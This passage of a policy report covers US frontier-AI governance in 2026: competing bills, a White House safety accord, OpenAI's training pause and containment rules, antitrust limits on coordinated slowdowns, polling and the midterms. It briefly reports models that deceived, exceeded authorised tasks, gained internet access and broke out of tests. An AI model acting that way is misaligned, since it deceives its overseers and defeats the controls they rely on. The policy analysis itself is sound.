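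Senate leaders were more open to a bill but doubted one would pass. Majority Leader John Thune was working on one with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and said they would see "if it gets any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect a solution ready for a vote. Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee responsible, wondered whether the parties could agree. Several senators said Senate Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at that day's policy lunch.

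Besides the FRONTIER Act in the House, four proposals were competing for attention.

| Sponsors | What the bill would do | Who would get new powers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Set up a programme to test advanced AI and assess the risk of incidents, including loss of control | Energy Department |
| Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Require a "kill switch" in powerful frontier models and allow the government to order a shutdown | Department of Homeland Security |
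| Senators John Thune (Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | Build on an earlier bill about AI innovation and accountability; the new text was still unpublished in mid-September | Not yet known in mid-September |
| Senator Bernie Sanders (independent) and Representative Greg Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |

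Hawley presented his bill as a way to formalise what the administration was already doing. He was glad that officials were testing models informally, but wanted "a little more process around it" so that the tests would continue. Unlike Biden's executive order, his bill would protect testing from a change of president. Hawley had also opened an investigation of OpenAI over the hack.

The Lieu–Moran bill would go further, since it would let officials stop a model instead of only studying it. Open-source developers would probably raise the same objection to it that they raised to the shutdown rule in SB 1047.

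The Sanders–Casar bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, is the closest Congress has come to the moratorium that the pause letter's signatories wanted in 2023. *Reason* argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) that the bill's list of precursor traits would criminalise AI that already exists. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress. Amodei had cited recursive self-improvement as one of two dangers, but he wanted developers to approach it very carefully, "if at all", and did not propose a criminal ban. Sanders was still asking for a pause and a ban in early December, when he called AI a "national emergency".

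None of the four had become law by then, partly because the warnings arrived less than two months before the midterm elections. The parties also disagreed about what a law was for. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, wanted strong federal standards and independent testing, and opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, rejected Trump's talk of a hoax but thought industry should write the first rules and Congress could "codify some of them".

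Some senators doubted that Congress could act on anything. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," said Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, in ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, asked why anyone expected Congress to manage AI when it could not pass a budget. Warner's remark fits Birkland's account of focusing events. The summer's hacks had injured nobody, and most senators evidently did not see them as such an event.

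Bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will control both houses, but Trump can veto whatever they pass, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each.

### The White House accord

At the meeting on 29 September, Trump had lunch with Amodei, Musk, Huang, Zuckerberg, Nadella, Google's Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, and Johnson, Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent also attended (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). Trump had promised that morning never to "stifle" AI. He signed a document about managing the danger two weeks after calling it a hoax.

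Six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with him: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, and to stop them from hacking. They also promised to give the staff who oversee the models enough authority to do their jobs. An independent auditor would assess whether the controls worked, and a committee of each company's board would review the findings, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

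Trump called the accord "morally binding" but announced no way of enforcing it. He mentioned a committee of about ten people to monitor the effort and someone to oversee the agreement. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that he also told reporters the companies were "going to be policing each other". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency most likely to act on a broken promise.

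The accord is probably best understood as an audit agreement. Its four points concern controls and oversight, and the companies did not agree to slow down, although several of their leaders had asked for a slowdown. An auditor who reports to a company's board is a weaker check than Amodei's evaluators, who could publish their findings. Amodei seemed to acknowledge that the matter was unsettled when he told reporters that the technology had "very real risks" and that the way to address them was "still under discussion".

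NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported doubts among academics. The companies were already taking some of the promised measures or had already promised them. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting so much faith in self-policing after the summer's hacks. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, thought only regulation, strong legal liability and an end to the race would reduce the risks. Shri Narayanan, also of the University of Southern California, was more favourable and thought the signatories had left room for innovation in safety as well as in capabilities. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed a path towards self-regulation but noted that it left open other questions about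 governing frontier AI.

The signatories wrote that "over time, it may make sense" to turn the steps into laws. In 2023 the Biden White House also described voluntary promises as a first step, but it was already drafting an executive order. In 2026 the president opposed legislation, and Johnson said after the meeting that the technology had overtaken the House's earlier work on AI principles and that consensus was "elusive". The signatories' sentence about future law is therefore a weaker sign of government action than the White House's similar statement was in 2023. It could still influence a later Congress, as the companies' published safety frameworks influenced California.

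Washington offered some help with the third step of Amodei's plan. A week before the lunch, during President Xi Jinping's visit, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump made clear that he did not want to go much further, asking, "Because we're leading, why would I want to do anything?"

### OpenAI slows itself down

Sacks had told the companies to slow down without asking permission, and OpenAI partly did. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success at a task. A broader pause followed. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Altman told CNBC during this pause, on the day of the White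 House lunch, that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model".

OpenAI had also just postponed GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to The News International's *Tech CEOs meet Trump as AI slowdown calls intensify* (2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal*, as cited by Reuters, reported that the model deceived more and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

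OpenAI's new internal rules are more demanding than anything in the accord:

- Frontier training runs have no live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the barriers that contain them.
- A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.
- Staff must make a "safety case", an argument from evidence that a model is safe enough, and the model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release.

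These are better evidence of sincerity than a signature at the White House because they require a sacrifice. OpenAI has said the stricter requirements are slowing its releases. But GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited only weeks for a replacement, far less than the year or two Amodei wanted to gain.

Managers can overrule internal rules. On the day of the lunch, the *New York Times* reported, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the Hugging Face hack. The November rules are stricter, but OpenAI still decides whether to follow them.

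### Why rivals may need permission to slow together

A company can slow down alone at any time, but this may achieve little because customers can move to a faster rival and the world's most advanced models will keep improving at nearly the same rate. Companies that slow down together avoid this problem but face a legal one.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat the worst of these, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal "per se", meaning that a defendant cannot justify them by their good effects. They judge other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Chatbot subscribers pay partly for future improvements, so an agreement between AI companies to improve their products more slowly looks somewhat like an agreement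 to limit output.

Safety is a poor defence in antitrust cases, even under the rule of reason. In 1978 a US engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that low-priced engineering endangered the public. The Court replied, in effect, that a trade group may not decide that competition itself is dangerous, and that such arguments should be made to Congress. After Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated and verified pause in AI development in June, Felstead (2026) concluded in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent one.

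Amodei asked for a narrow waiver that would let rivals hold certain safety conversations, and thought governments needed only to permit the talks, not join them. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or for legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They accuse the companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, and want an injunction and triple damages. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs built their case almost entirely from public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer, Altman's reply as an acceptance and Lehane's remark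 as confirmation. They argue that asking for a waiver shows that the companies knew the risk, and that going ahead without one shows intent. They do not claim that the safety fears are fake.

The companies' obvious answer is that two executives who publicly agree about a danger have not agreed to restrict anything. Anthropic and OpenAI each made a promise about evaluators that it could keep without the other. But the suit makes public statements riskier, because an executive who supports a slowdown now has to consider how a plaintiff's lawyer would quote them.

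Experts in competition law mostly want to clear up uncertainty about antitrust rules without granting immunity. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argued that fear of antitrust scrutiny could deter rivals from testing safety jointly and sharing information, even where the public would clearly benefit. A shorter version of these proposals in Lawfare describes legal safe harbours for responsible cooperation. Even without new legislation, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could state in guidance that they would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

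In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and proposed another way to structure safety talks until Washington provided real leadership. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance.

Guidance would probably be enough for sharing test results or warning a rival about a dangerous flaw. It would do much less for an agreement to limit the rate of progress, the part of Amodei's plan that would gain time. Guidance also does not bind courts or private plaintiffs, so it would not have stopped the consumers' suit. The route is no easier in Europe, where, Constantin notes, the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004 and its only later assurance for standards agreed between competitors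 covers sustainability.

A statute would avoid the legal risk of companies agreeing with one another to slow down. If Congress required every frontier developer to pass certain tests before training a larger model, they would all slow down without having agreed to anything. Johnson's advice that companies slow down themselves if they want to is sound for one company acting alone but legally risky for several acting together.

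### What binds anyone

By that measure, the autumn's results are weak. In the accord, six companies promise to do moderately useful things, but no agency is responsible for enforcing it. OpenAI's internal rules include the strictest duty, to hold back a model that fails its tests, but they apply only to OpenAI, which can rewrite them. Congress had enacted nothing that was in force by December.

California can legally enforce some of the promises that Trump called "morally binding." Under SB 53, the state can fine a large developer for breaking a new rule once the developer has written it into its framework.

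The companies' warnings did not weaken any existing rule. Trump's talk of a hoax was hostile, but he had already opposed binding rules before September, and the warnings seem to have moved him from dismissing the problem to sponsoring an accord about it. Whether the accord prevented a national law is less clear. No bill had a majority in mid-September, two weeks before anyone signed the accord.

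## Voters: polls, message experiments and the 2026 midterms

In most of the earlier episodes, warnings reached lawmakers directly. Scott Wiener heard them at gatherings in San Francisco, and JD Vance in a White House briefing. Warnings could also work through voters, by making politicians fear losing their seats if they didn't pass rules. For that to happen, the warnings have to raise public concern, and the concern has to affect votes. American polls from 2026 give little evidence that warnings raise concern. The midterm elections of 3 November, seven weeks after AI company heads called for a slowdown, tested whether concern affects votes.

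### Concern before and after the warnings

Americans have become much more negative about AI since 2021. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that chose their respondents at random, leaving out polls that anyone can sign up to answer. All five found more people with a negative view of AI than a positive one. In a November 2021 Pew Research Center survey, Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned by about two to one. By June 2026, the ratio was nearly six to one, with 52% more concerned and 9% more excited. Pew changed the wording of its question slightly in between, but not enough to explain a shift of that size.

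That rise coincided with ChatGPT, fake images and job worries as well as the experts' warnings, so it can't be credited to the warnings alone. Polls from 2026 are more useful because they were taken before and after two alarms, over Claude Mythos in April and over the pace of development in September. In February, 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). When the AP-NORC Center asked 2,140 adults a similar question in the last week of September, 64% said too fast and 8% too slow, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). The margin of error was 2.9 points.

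YouGov (2026) got a higher figure, 71%, in May, but it surveys volunteers from an online panel, the kind of sample Roser excluded. Quinnipiac University asked twice whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The share expecting more harm was 55% in March and 53% in September, so the year's warnings mostly matched what the public already believed.

Voters may have divided by party, though. In YouGov's poll at the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's poll in late September, the figures were 76% and 54%. Ten days before that poll began, President Trump had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. A week after his remark, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans rated the risks of AI "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*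 (2026). The pollsters used different questions and samples, so the size of the gap is uncertain, and Democrats were already slightly more worried in June. But the timing suggests that some Republicans followed the president. That would be a backlash of a kind, although most Republicans still thought AI was advancing too quickly.

### Extinction, misuse and loss of control

The most quoted figure of the autumn comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. It found that 38% of Americans were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". The wording makes it easy to agree, since "could" and "potentially" each allow for a remote possibility, and it leaves open how the threat would arise.

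The Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that studies public attitudes to AI, seems to have found the opposite. It surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries and reported that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. Campaigners have cited this as evidence that talk of catastrophe is tiring the public.

The Seismic and Quinnipiac figures aren't comparable. Quinnipiac interviewed only Americans, and its survival question covered any danger from AI, including people using it as a weapon. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Concern in this one poll fell from 73% on the broad question to 33% when people had to choose between narrower dangers, a bigger drop than the one Seismic reported.

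The fall in concern that Seismic reported is also doubtful as a trend. It holds only if both surveys used the same question and answer options in the same countries. Pew's measure of concern rose steeply over a longer period. Seismic also published its figures before the warnings of September 2026. The fall is at least as likely to reflect a change in how people answered the survey as a drop in public worry.

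### Favouring rules without voting on them

A large majority of people support regulation, whatever they fear. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed this. In the same poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise summarized its own poll as showing that people want to slow development but not stop it. Transformer published a poll for a series on the 2028 election, with a headline stating that voters want the next president to back a slowdown.

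But people can favour a rule without it deciding their vote. Political scientists call the weight a person gives an issue its salience. Huang (2026) reports in *美国中期选举*, for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that voters in a Pew poll shortly before the midterms ranked AI 11th of 16 issues, with the economy first. After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal found that AI came last on its list of what had driven people's votes, at 1%. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, gave the figure at a discussion reported by Mills (2026) in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

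In an NBC exit poll, by contrast, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to *The AI Factions*, a guide to AI politics from the Higher Ground Institute (Gage, 2026). Both results can be right, because voters who have to pick one reason will usually pick the cost of living but can still call AI a major factor when asked about it separately. The single-reason question is the better guide for a politician deciding what to risk a seat on.

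Distrust weakens the link further, because voters who want rules also have to believe that somebody will write them. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% trusted Democrats and 21% trusted Republicans. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), published the same week, gave Democrats a lead of 42% to 29% on AI. Only 13% of Quinnipiac's respondents said they saw no difference between the parties, but they had to volunteer that answer, so the Democratic lead probably rested on weak preferences. In January, Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported that 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, about the same as in 2023.

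Public support on its own rarely produces laws. In a 2014 study of nearly 1,800 American policy questions, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that the wishes of average citizens had almost no independent effect on what the government did, while those of organised interests and the wealthy had much more. But few of those questions decided elections, so the finding is weaker evidence about issues on which voters punish politicians.

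### Do extinction warnings move people?

In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, tested how warnings about different harms from AI affected people's willingness to act. It randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms, then combined measures of their willingness to act into an index. The trial was preregistered, meaning that the researchers committed to their analysis in advance.

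| Harm described | Score on the index |
| --- | --- |
| Damage to the environment | 100 |
| Job loss | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The index ranks the messages against one another, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers took action. The trial did include a real choice, whether to sign a petition for AI regulation, and more than a quarter of participants had signed by the end.

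Trippenbach and colleagues found a similar result in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about extinction did worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children did best. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't see themselves in the story. These explanations are plausible, but a test of which message does best can't distinguish between them.

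Warnings about extinction from AI don't seem to distract the public from AI's present harms, as some critics feared in 2023. In experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. The experiments leave open whether such warnings take attention away from present problems in legislatures, where time is short.

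Extinction warnings probably persuade people that a danger exists but give them little to do about it, whereas a nearby data centre is something they can oppose. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites a Politico poll in which 37% of respondents would support a new data centre in their area and 28% would oppose it. Support fell to 23% if the centre added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it added $50.

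Legislators may respond differently from the public. A team of three at ControlAI, a British campaign group, used the extinction argument to persuade more than a hundred members of the UK Parliament to publicly back AI safety measures. Britain still has no frontier AI law, so the endorsements committed members to little, but they suggest that the extinction argument can work well in private meetings even though it is the least effective message for a mass movement.

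*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analyses a German government survey of 1,506 people from June 2023, four weeks after the extinction statement. It uses a Bayesian network, a statistical map of which answers help to predict which others. Support for legal requirements for AI depended strongly on whether people thought the EU's planned rules were adequate, and on their political leaning. The first link is close to circular, since people who find the EU's rules too weak will want legal requirements. The link with political leaning implies that people who hear warnings about AI already have a view of regulation in general, which would help explain the partisan gap in the American polls.

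### The money

Campaign groups on both sides spent heavily on the midterms, mostly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with a candidate. Using Transformer's tracker of federal filings, Gage puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million as of 6 November, with $44.4 million from supporters of regulation and $27.9 million from the industry side. The *Washington Post*, as cited by Huang, had counted more than $185 million from AI giants before the vote. That total probably includes donations the committees had not spent and advertising on AI policy itself.

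| Groups | Main backers | What they want | Record in the general election |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman with Anna Brockman | One federal law that overrides the states | Lost all three competitive races it entered; won safe seats and one in Florida |
| Public First | Anthropic, which gave $40 million | Binding rules for frontier developers | All four of its Democrats won; four of its five Republicans lost |
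| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | To make AI industry money a liability for candidates | Every candidate they targeted lost |

Gage credits the last two groups with eleven defeats in eleven attempts. Both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted, so they beat ten people. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage warns that the effect of the groups' spending is hard to separate from the effect of the Democratic wave.

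Party explains Public First's results better than AI policy does. The network backed candidates in both parties with the same aim, and its Democrats won while its Republicans mostly lost. In Florida's 25th district, its Republican candidate, Scott Singer, lost to Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future. Public First's winners included Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, who will represent San Francisco in Congress.

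The industry's defeats may still affect how lawmakers behave. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in promised backing, and a threat of that size could make a member of Congress hesitate to sponsor a strict bill. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects members to fear such groups less now. The belief that industry money has no power is enough to change votes in Congress, though it might be wrong, since the group ended the campaign with more than $20 million unspent and says it is preparing for 2028.

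### Data centres on the ballot

Voters could express a view on AI most directly in 41 local ballot measures across ten states, nearly half of them in Ohio. They sided against data centres in 40. By Mills's count, they passed 27 measures that restricted building or registered opposition to it, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a proposed review requirement. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that passed restrictions.

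The result is lopsided, but these towns don't represent the whole country, because local opponents had often put the question on the ballot in response to a nearby project. The opponents complained about electricity bills, water and the landscape. Cygnal's focus groups described data centres as "soulless" buildings where nobody worked.

Frontier risk played a small part. Persily thought that AI executives' own warnings about job losses and other dangers had reinforced people's anxieties, and that a broader unease about AI affected how they saw the buildings. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard from voters who felt that the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, but who weren't angry about any one thing AI had done. This is the best available account of how alarm could have affected votes, though it rests on impressions.

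### Was there a mandate?

Representative Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, cites the ballot measures and the exit poll in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) and concludes that candidates who promised rules on AI won. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win. In *The AI Election* (2026), the campaign group Tech Oversight counted 136 federal and governors' races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account, at an estimated cost of $60 million. From 2020 to 2024, Democrats and their allies ran two advertisements that mentioned "Big Tech".

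Hashim, whose newsletter favours strong regulation and would gain from declaring a mandate, judged instead that AI had not decided most people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. His view is more convincing, because although candidates who promised AI rules won, so did Democrats almost everywhere, including one whom the industry's own network supported. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached, but Abbott lost and Shapiro won.

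The advertisements are better evidence, because campaigns test a message before they spend money on it. But their most common themes were the cost of living and politicians beholden to rich donors. Some candidates warned of AI's dangers, which Tech Oversight counts among the newer messages. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) suggests that AI mattered through its connection to issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and corruption. If that is right, voters gave Democrats a mandate to stand up to technology companies but left them to work out what it meant for frontier models.

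### The 2027 Congress

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let states keep stricter laws, give independent evaluators embedded access to the largest developers, require reports of near misses as well as serious incidents, and address recursive self-improvement. The government could order corrections or pause a model if its developer failed to reduce catastrophic risk adequately, whereas the July version allowed a halt only when the danger was imminent.

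Two of these additions, the embedded evaluators and the attention to self-improvement, closely follow Dario Amodei's September essay. No poll had shown public demand for embedded evaluators. The July hacks could explain the stricter reporting, but not the interest in self-improvement. So the autumn's warnings probably did change a federal bill, by influencing its author.

Trahan also wrote that Americans expect "more than merely" the prevention of a disaster. She listed liability for AI agents and the future of people's jobs among their worries, which fits the results of the message experiments. Hashim expects Congress to pass something stronger than the July bill within months, with compulsory testing and approval for the most powerful models, and thinks strict liability or limits on data centres are possible. Irwin and colleagues are less sure that the party will stay united, since many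 different kinds of Democrat won. Some will want the ban on superintelligence that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have proposed, and others will want data centres built.

By Hashim's count the morning after the election, Democrats could end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 House members. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans to pass one. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 House members if everyone votes, so they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House. Few Republicans have voted to defy Trump on AI except when the vote was nearly unanimous.

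Hashim thinks Trump might sign a strong bill, because he hates losing and the companies are softening their opposition. This is a guess about Trump's mood, and his remarks in September suggest otherwise. Trump could also let a bill become law by leaving it unsigned for ten days while Congress is in session. Or Democrats could attach AI rules to a defence or spending bill that he would be reluctant to veto, as Republicans tried to do with preemption in 2025.

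The new majority can use some of its powers without the president's signature. Its committees can summon company executives and demand documents. It can also block any bill that overrides state laws, which would protect the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois from Congress until at least January 2029.

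## How the cases compare

The eight episodes began with different kinds of alarm and had very different outcomes. Only two of them, the EU's Act and the state laws that followed California's veto, produced binding duties for frontier developers that were in force by December 2026.

| Episode | What set off the alarm | Who voiced it | First response | Final rule | Still standing? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
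| EU AI Act | ChatGPT and the warnings of spring 2023 | Signatories of the pause letter, then the MEPs drafting the Act | Parliament's rules for foundation models | Two tiers of duties for general-purpose models | Yes, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Biden's measures | The same | Scientists and company heads, including Sam Altman | Voluntary commitments | A duty to report to the government | No; Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
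| Bletchley and Britain | The same | Scientists, and technology investors advising Sunak | A summit and a testing institute | None; a clause in a cyber bill is before Parliament | The institute is; Labour's promised law never appeared |
| SB 1047 | The same | Researchers and activists in San Francisco | A bill that banned unreasonably risky releases | None | No; Newsom vetoed it |
| Later state laws | The veto, and experiments in which models deceived people | Newsom's experts and Scott Wiener | A disclosure bill in California | Laws in California, New York and Illinois | Yes; only California's is in force so far |
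| Campaign to override state laws | Mainly the number of state AI bills | Technology companies and Republicans | A ten-year ban on state rules, which failed | An executive order against state laws | Yes, but it overrides no law by itself |
| Claude Mythos | A model that could find and exploit software flaws | Anthropic, then the Treasury | Limits on who could use the model | A voluntary review before release | Yes |
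| Call for a slowdown | AI agents that broke out of tests, and faster AI research | The heads of the leading AI companies | Trump called the danger a hoax | A White House accord without enforcement | Yes |

The same wave of warnings in 2023 lies behind the first four cases in the table. The EU adopted binding duties, Biden issued an executive order that his successor revoked, Britain set up an AI safety institute, and California's governor vetoed a bill. Since the same alarm led to four such different results, local conditions must have mattered a great deal.

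### The claim that alarm backfires

One of the two claims critics make about the warnings is that they strengthen AI law more than the critics would like. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) argue in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, a paper for the Abundance Institute, that frightening language pushes politicians towards harsh rules. Legislators in the United States had introduced more than 90 AI bills by midsummer 2023, and by April 2024 there were nearly 600 in the states and nearly 100 in Congress.

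In Techdirt's *2024*, a review of that year's debate, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues that campaigners scare people, politicians respond with vague and extreme rules that ignore trade-offs, and the politicians then regret it. Her main examples are the EU AI Act and California's SB 1047. Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's lead author, said that "the regulatory bar maybe has been set too high". She writes that SB 1047's liability rules surprised academics and start-ups, who organised against the bill.

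The European example fits her argument badly. Mazzini was worried about how much the Act covered, but most of that breadth comes from the Commission's 2021 proposal, which predates the warnings. When the EU retreated in 2026, it postponed the rules for high-risk uses, the part of the Act that the alarm had influenced least, and left the rules for models alone.

In *Empires of Exceptionalism*, a comparison for the Brussels think tank ECIPE, Lee-Makiyama and Lozano give a different reason why the EU succeeded and California failed. They call ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment" that sped up an EU law that might otherwise have died. European governments also had a reason to act unrelated to catastrophe, because member states might have written conflicting laws and split the single market if the EU had waited. California faced no visible harm from waiting.

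That explanation is useful, but their account of SB 1047 is less reliable. They write that the bill dealt only with disasters that would end humanity, although it also covered cyberattacks causing $500 million in damage. They also describe a new regulator that legislators had already removed from the bill.

None of the eight episodes left a government with less law than it had before the alarm, which is the plainest meaning of "backfire". The US federal government and Britain had no legal duties for frontier developers in 2022 and have none now, while the EU and three American states have gained some. SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047, but California had nothing of the kind before it. *Innovation Can't Win*, an article published by the education company DeepLearning.AI in autumn 2024, blamed "visions of doom" for restrictive laws and called the veto of SB 1047 a narrow escape. It also warned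 that legislators might bring back a modified bill and that the governor might sign it.

Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argued from a position sympathetic to the safety movement that alarm can also backfire by wasting an opportunity. He reasoned that rules against future dangers are unpopular because their burdens come immediately and their benefits come later, and that dramatic warnings that do not come true make officials doubt the next ones. For example, he said some decision-makers came to see AI-assisted pathogens as more urgent than the evidence justified, so campaigners lost credibility when later tests were reassuring.

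Later events support part of Leicht's argument. David Sacks's remark about Anthropic's "Chicken Little routine" shows that earlier warnings had lost the company some trust, though he still accepted its warning about Mythos. Leicht also predicted that SB 1047's opponents would be more effective the next time. They returned with far more money, but Newsom signed SB 53 less than ten months after Leicht's article appeared. Nobody can observe what a quieter campaign would have won in 2024. The strongest support for the view that it would have won more comes from Dario Amodei, who shared the campaigners' fears and blamed much of the opposition on how they had drafted the bill.

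The advice to let the panic pass has held up less well. *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and Regulatory Caution*, published in May 2023 by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, described a predictable cycle in which fear of a new technology rises, peaks and fades as people get used to it. It compared generative AI with the printing press and the phonograph. More than three years later, Americans use AI far more and are more worried about it.

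### Promises in place of rules

Other critics accept that alarm has consequences but think it benefits the companies. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that people who warn of extinction from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI able to do most things that people can, have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. In the institute's view, they make flawed products look all-powerful, which attracts users and investors, and they encourage the idea of an arms race that America must win against China. The institute also argues that the promise of AGI gives governments an excuse to neglect the harm AI does now.

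Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By*, also worry that such stories narrow the choices governments consider. They compared one manifesto-style text from each of three camps: people who fear extinction, people who want to speed AI up, and scholars concerned with present injustice. They conclude that all three can narrow the debate by treating AI's future as more settled than it is. Comparing three texts can show how this narrowing might happen, but not that it did. Few of the AI laws that American states have enacted concern frontier models, which is some evidence that the narrowing did not happen there.

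There is good evidence that voluntary promises have held back binding rules. OpenAI cited the White House commitments and the Bletchley declaration among its reasons for opposing SB 1047. British officials fear that their institute would lose its early access to models if there were a regulator. House Speaker Mike Johnson responded to the call for a slowdown by telling companies to police themselves. Events in June 2026 also support the arms race argument. Three days after Trump signed the order on reviewing dangerous models, the White House issued a memorandum on speeding up the use of such models for national security.

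However, the companies have also accepted binding duties. Anthropic supported SB 53, and both Anthropic and OpenAI backed the final laws in New York and Illinois. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, which it had opposed. The main duties in all three states fall only on the largest developers, so these companies were not asking for costs that would fall on smaller rivals.

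How much this proves depends on how much the duties burden companies. Anthropic said SB 53 mostly required what it was already doing. The Illinois audits are a better test because an outsider examines each company every year, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported those too. But the auditor still measures a company against the company's own framework.

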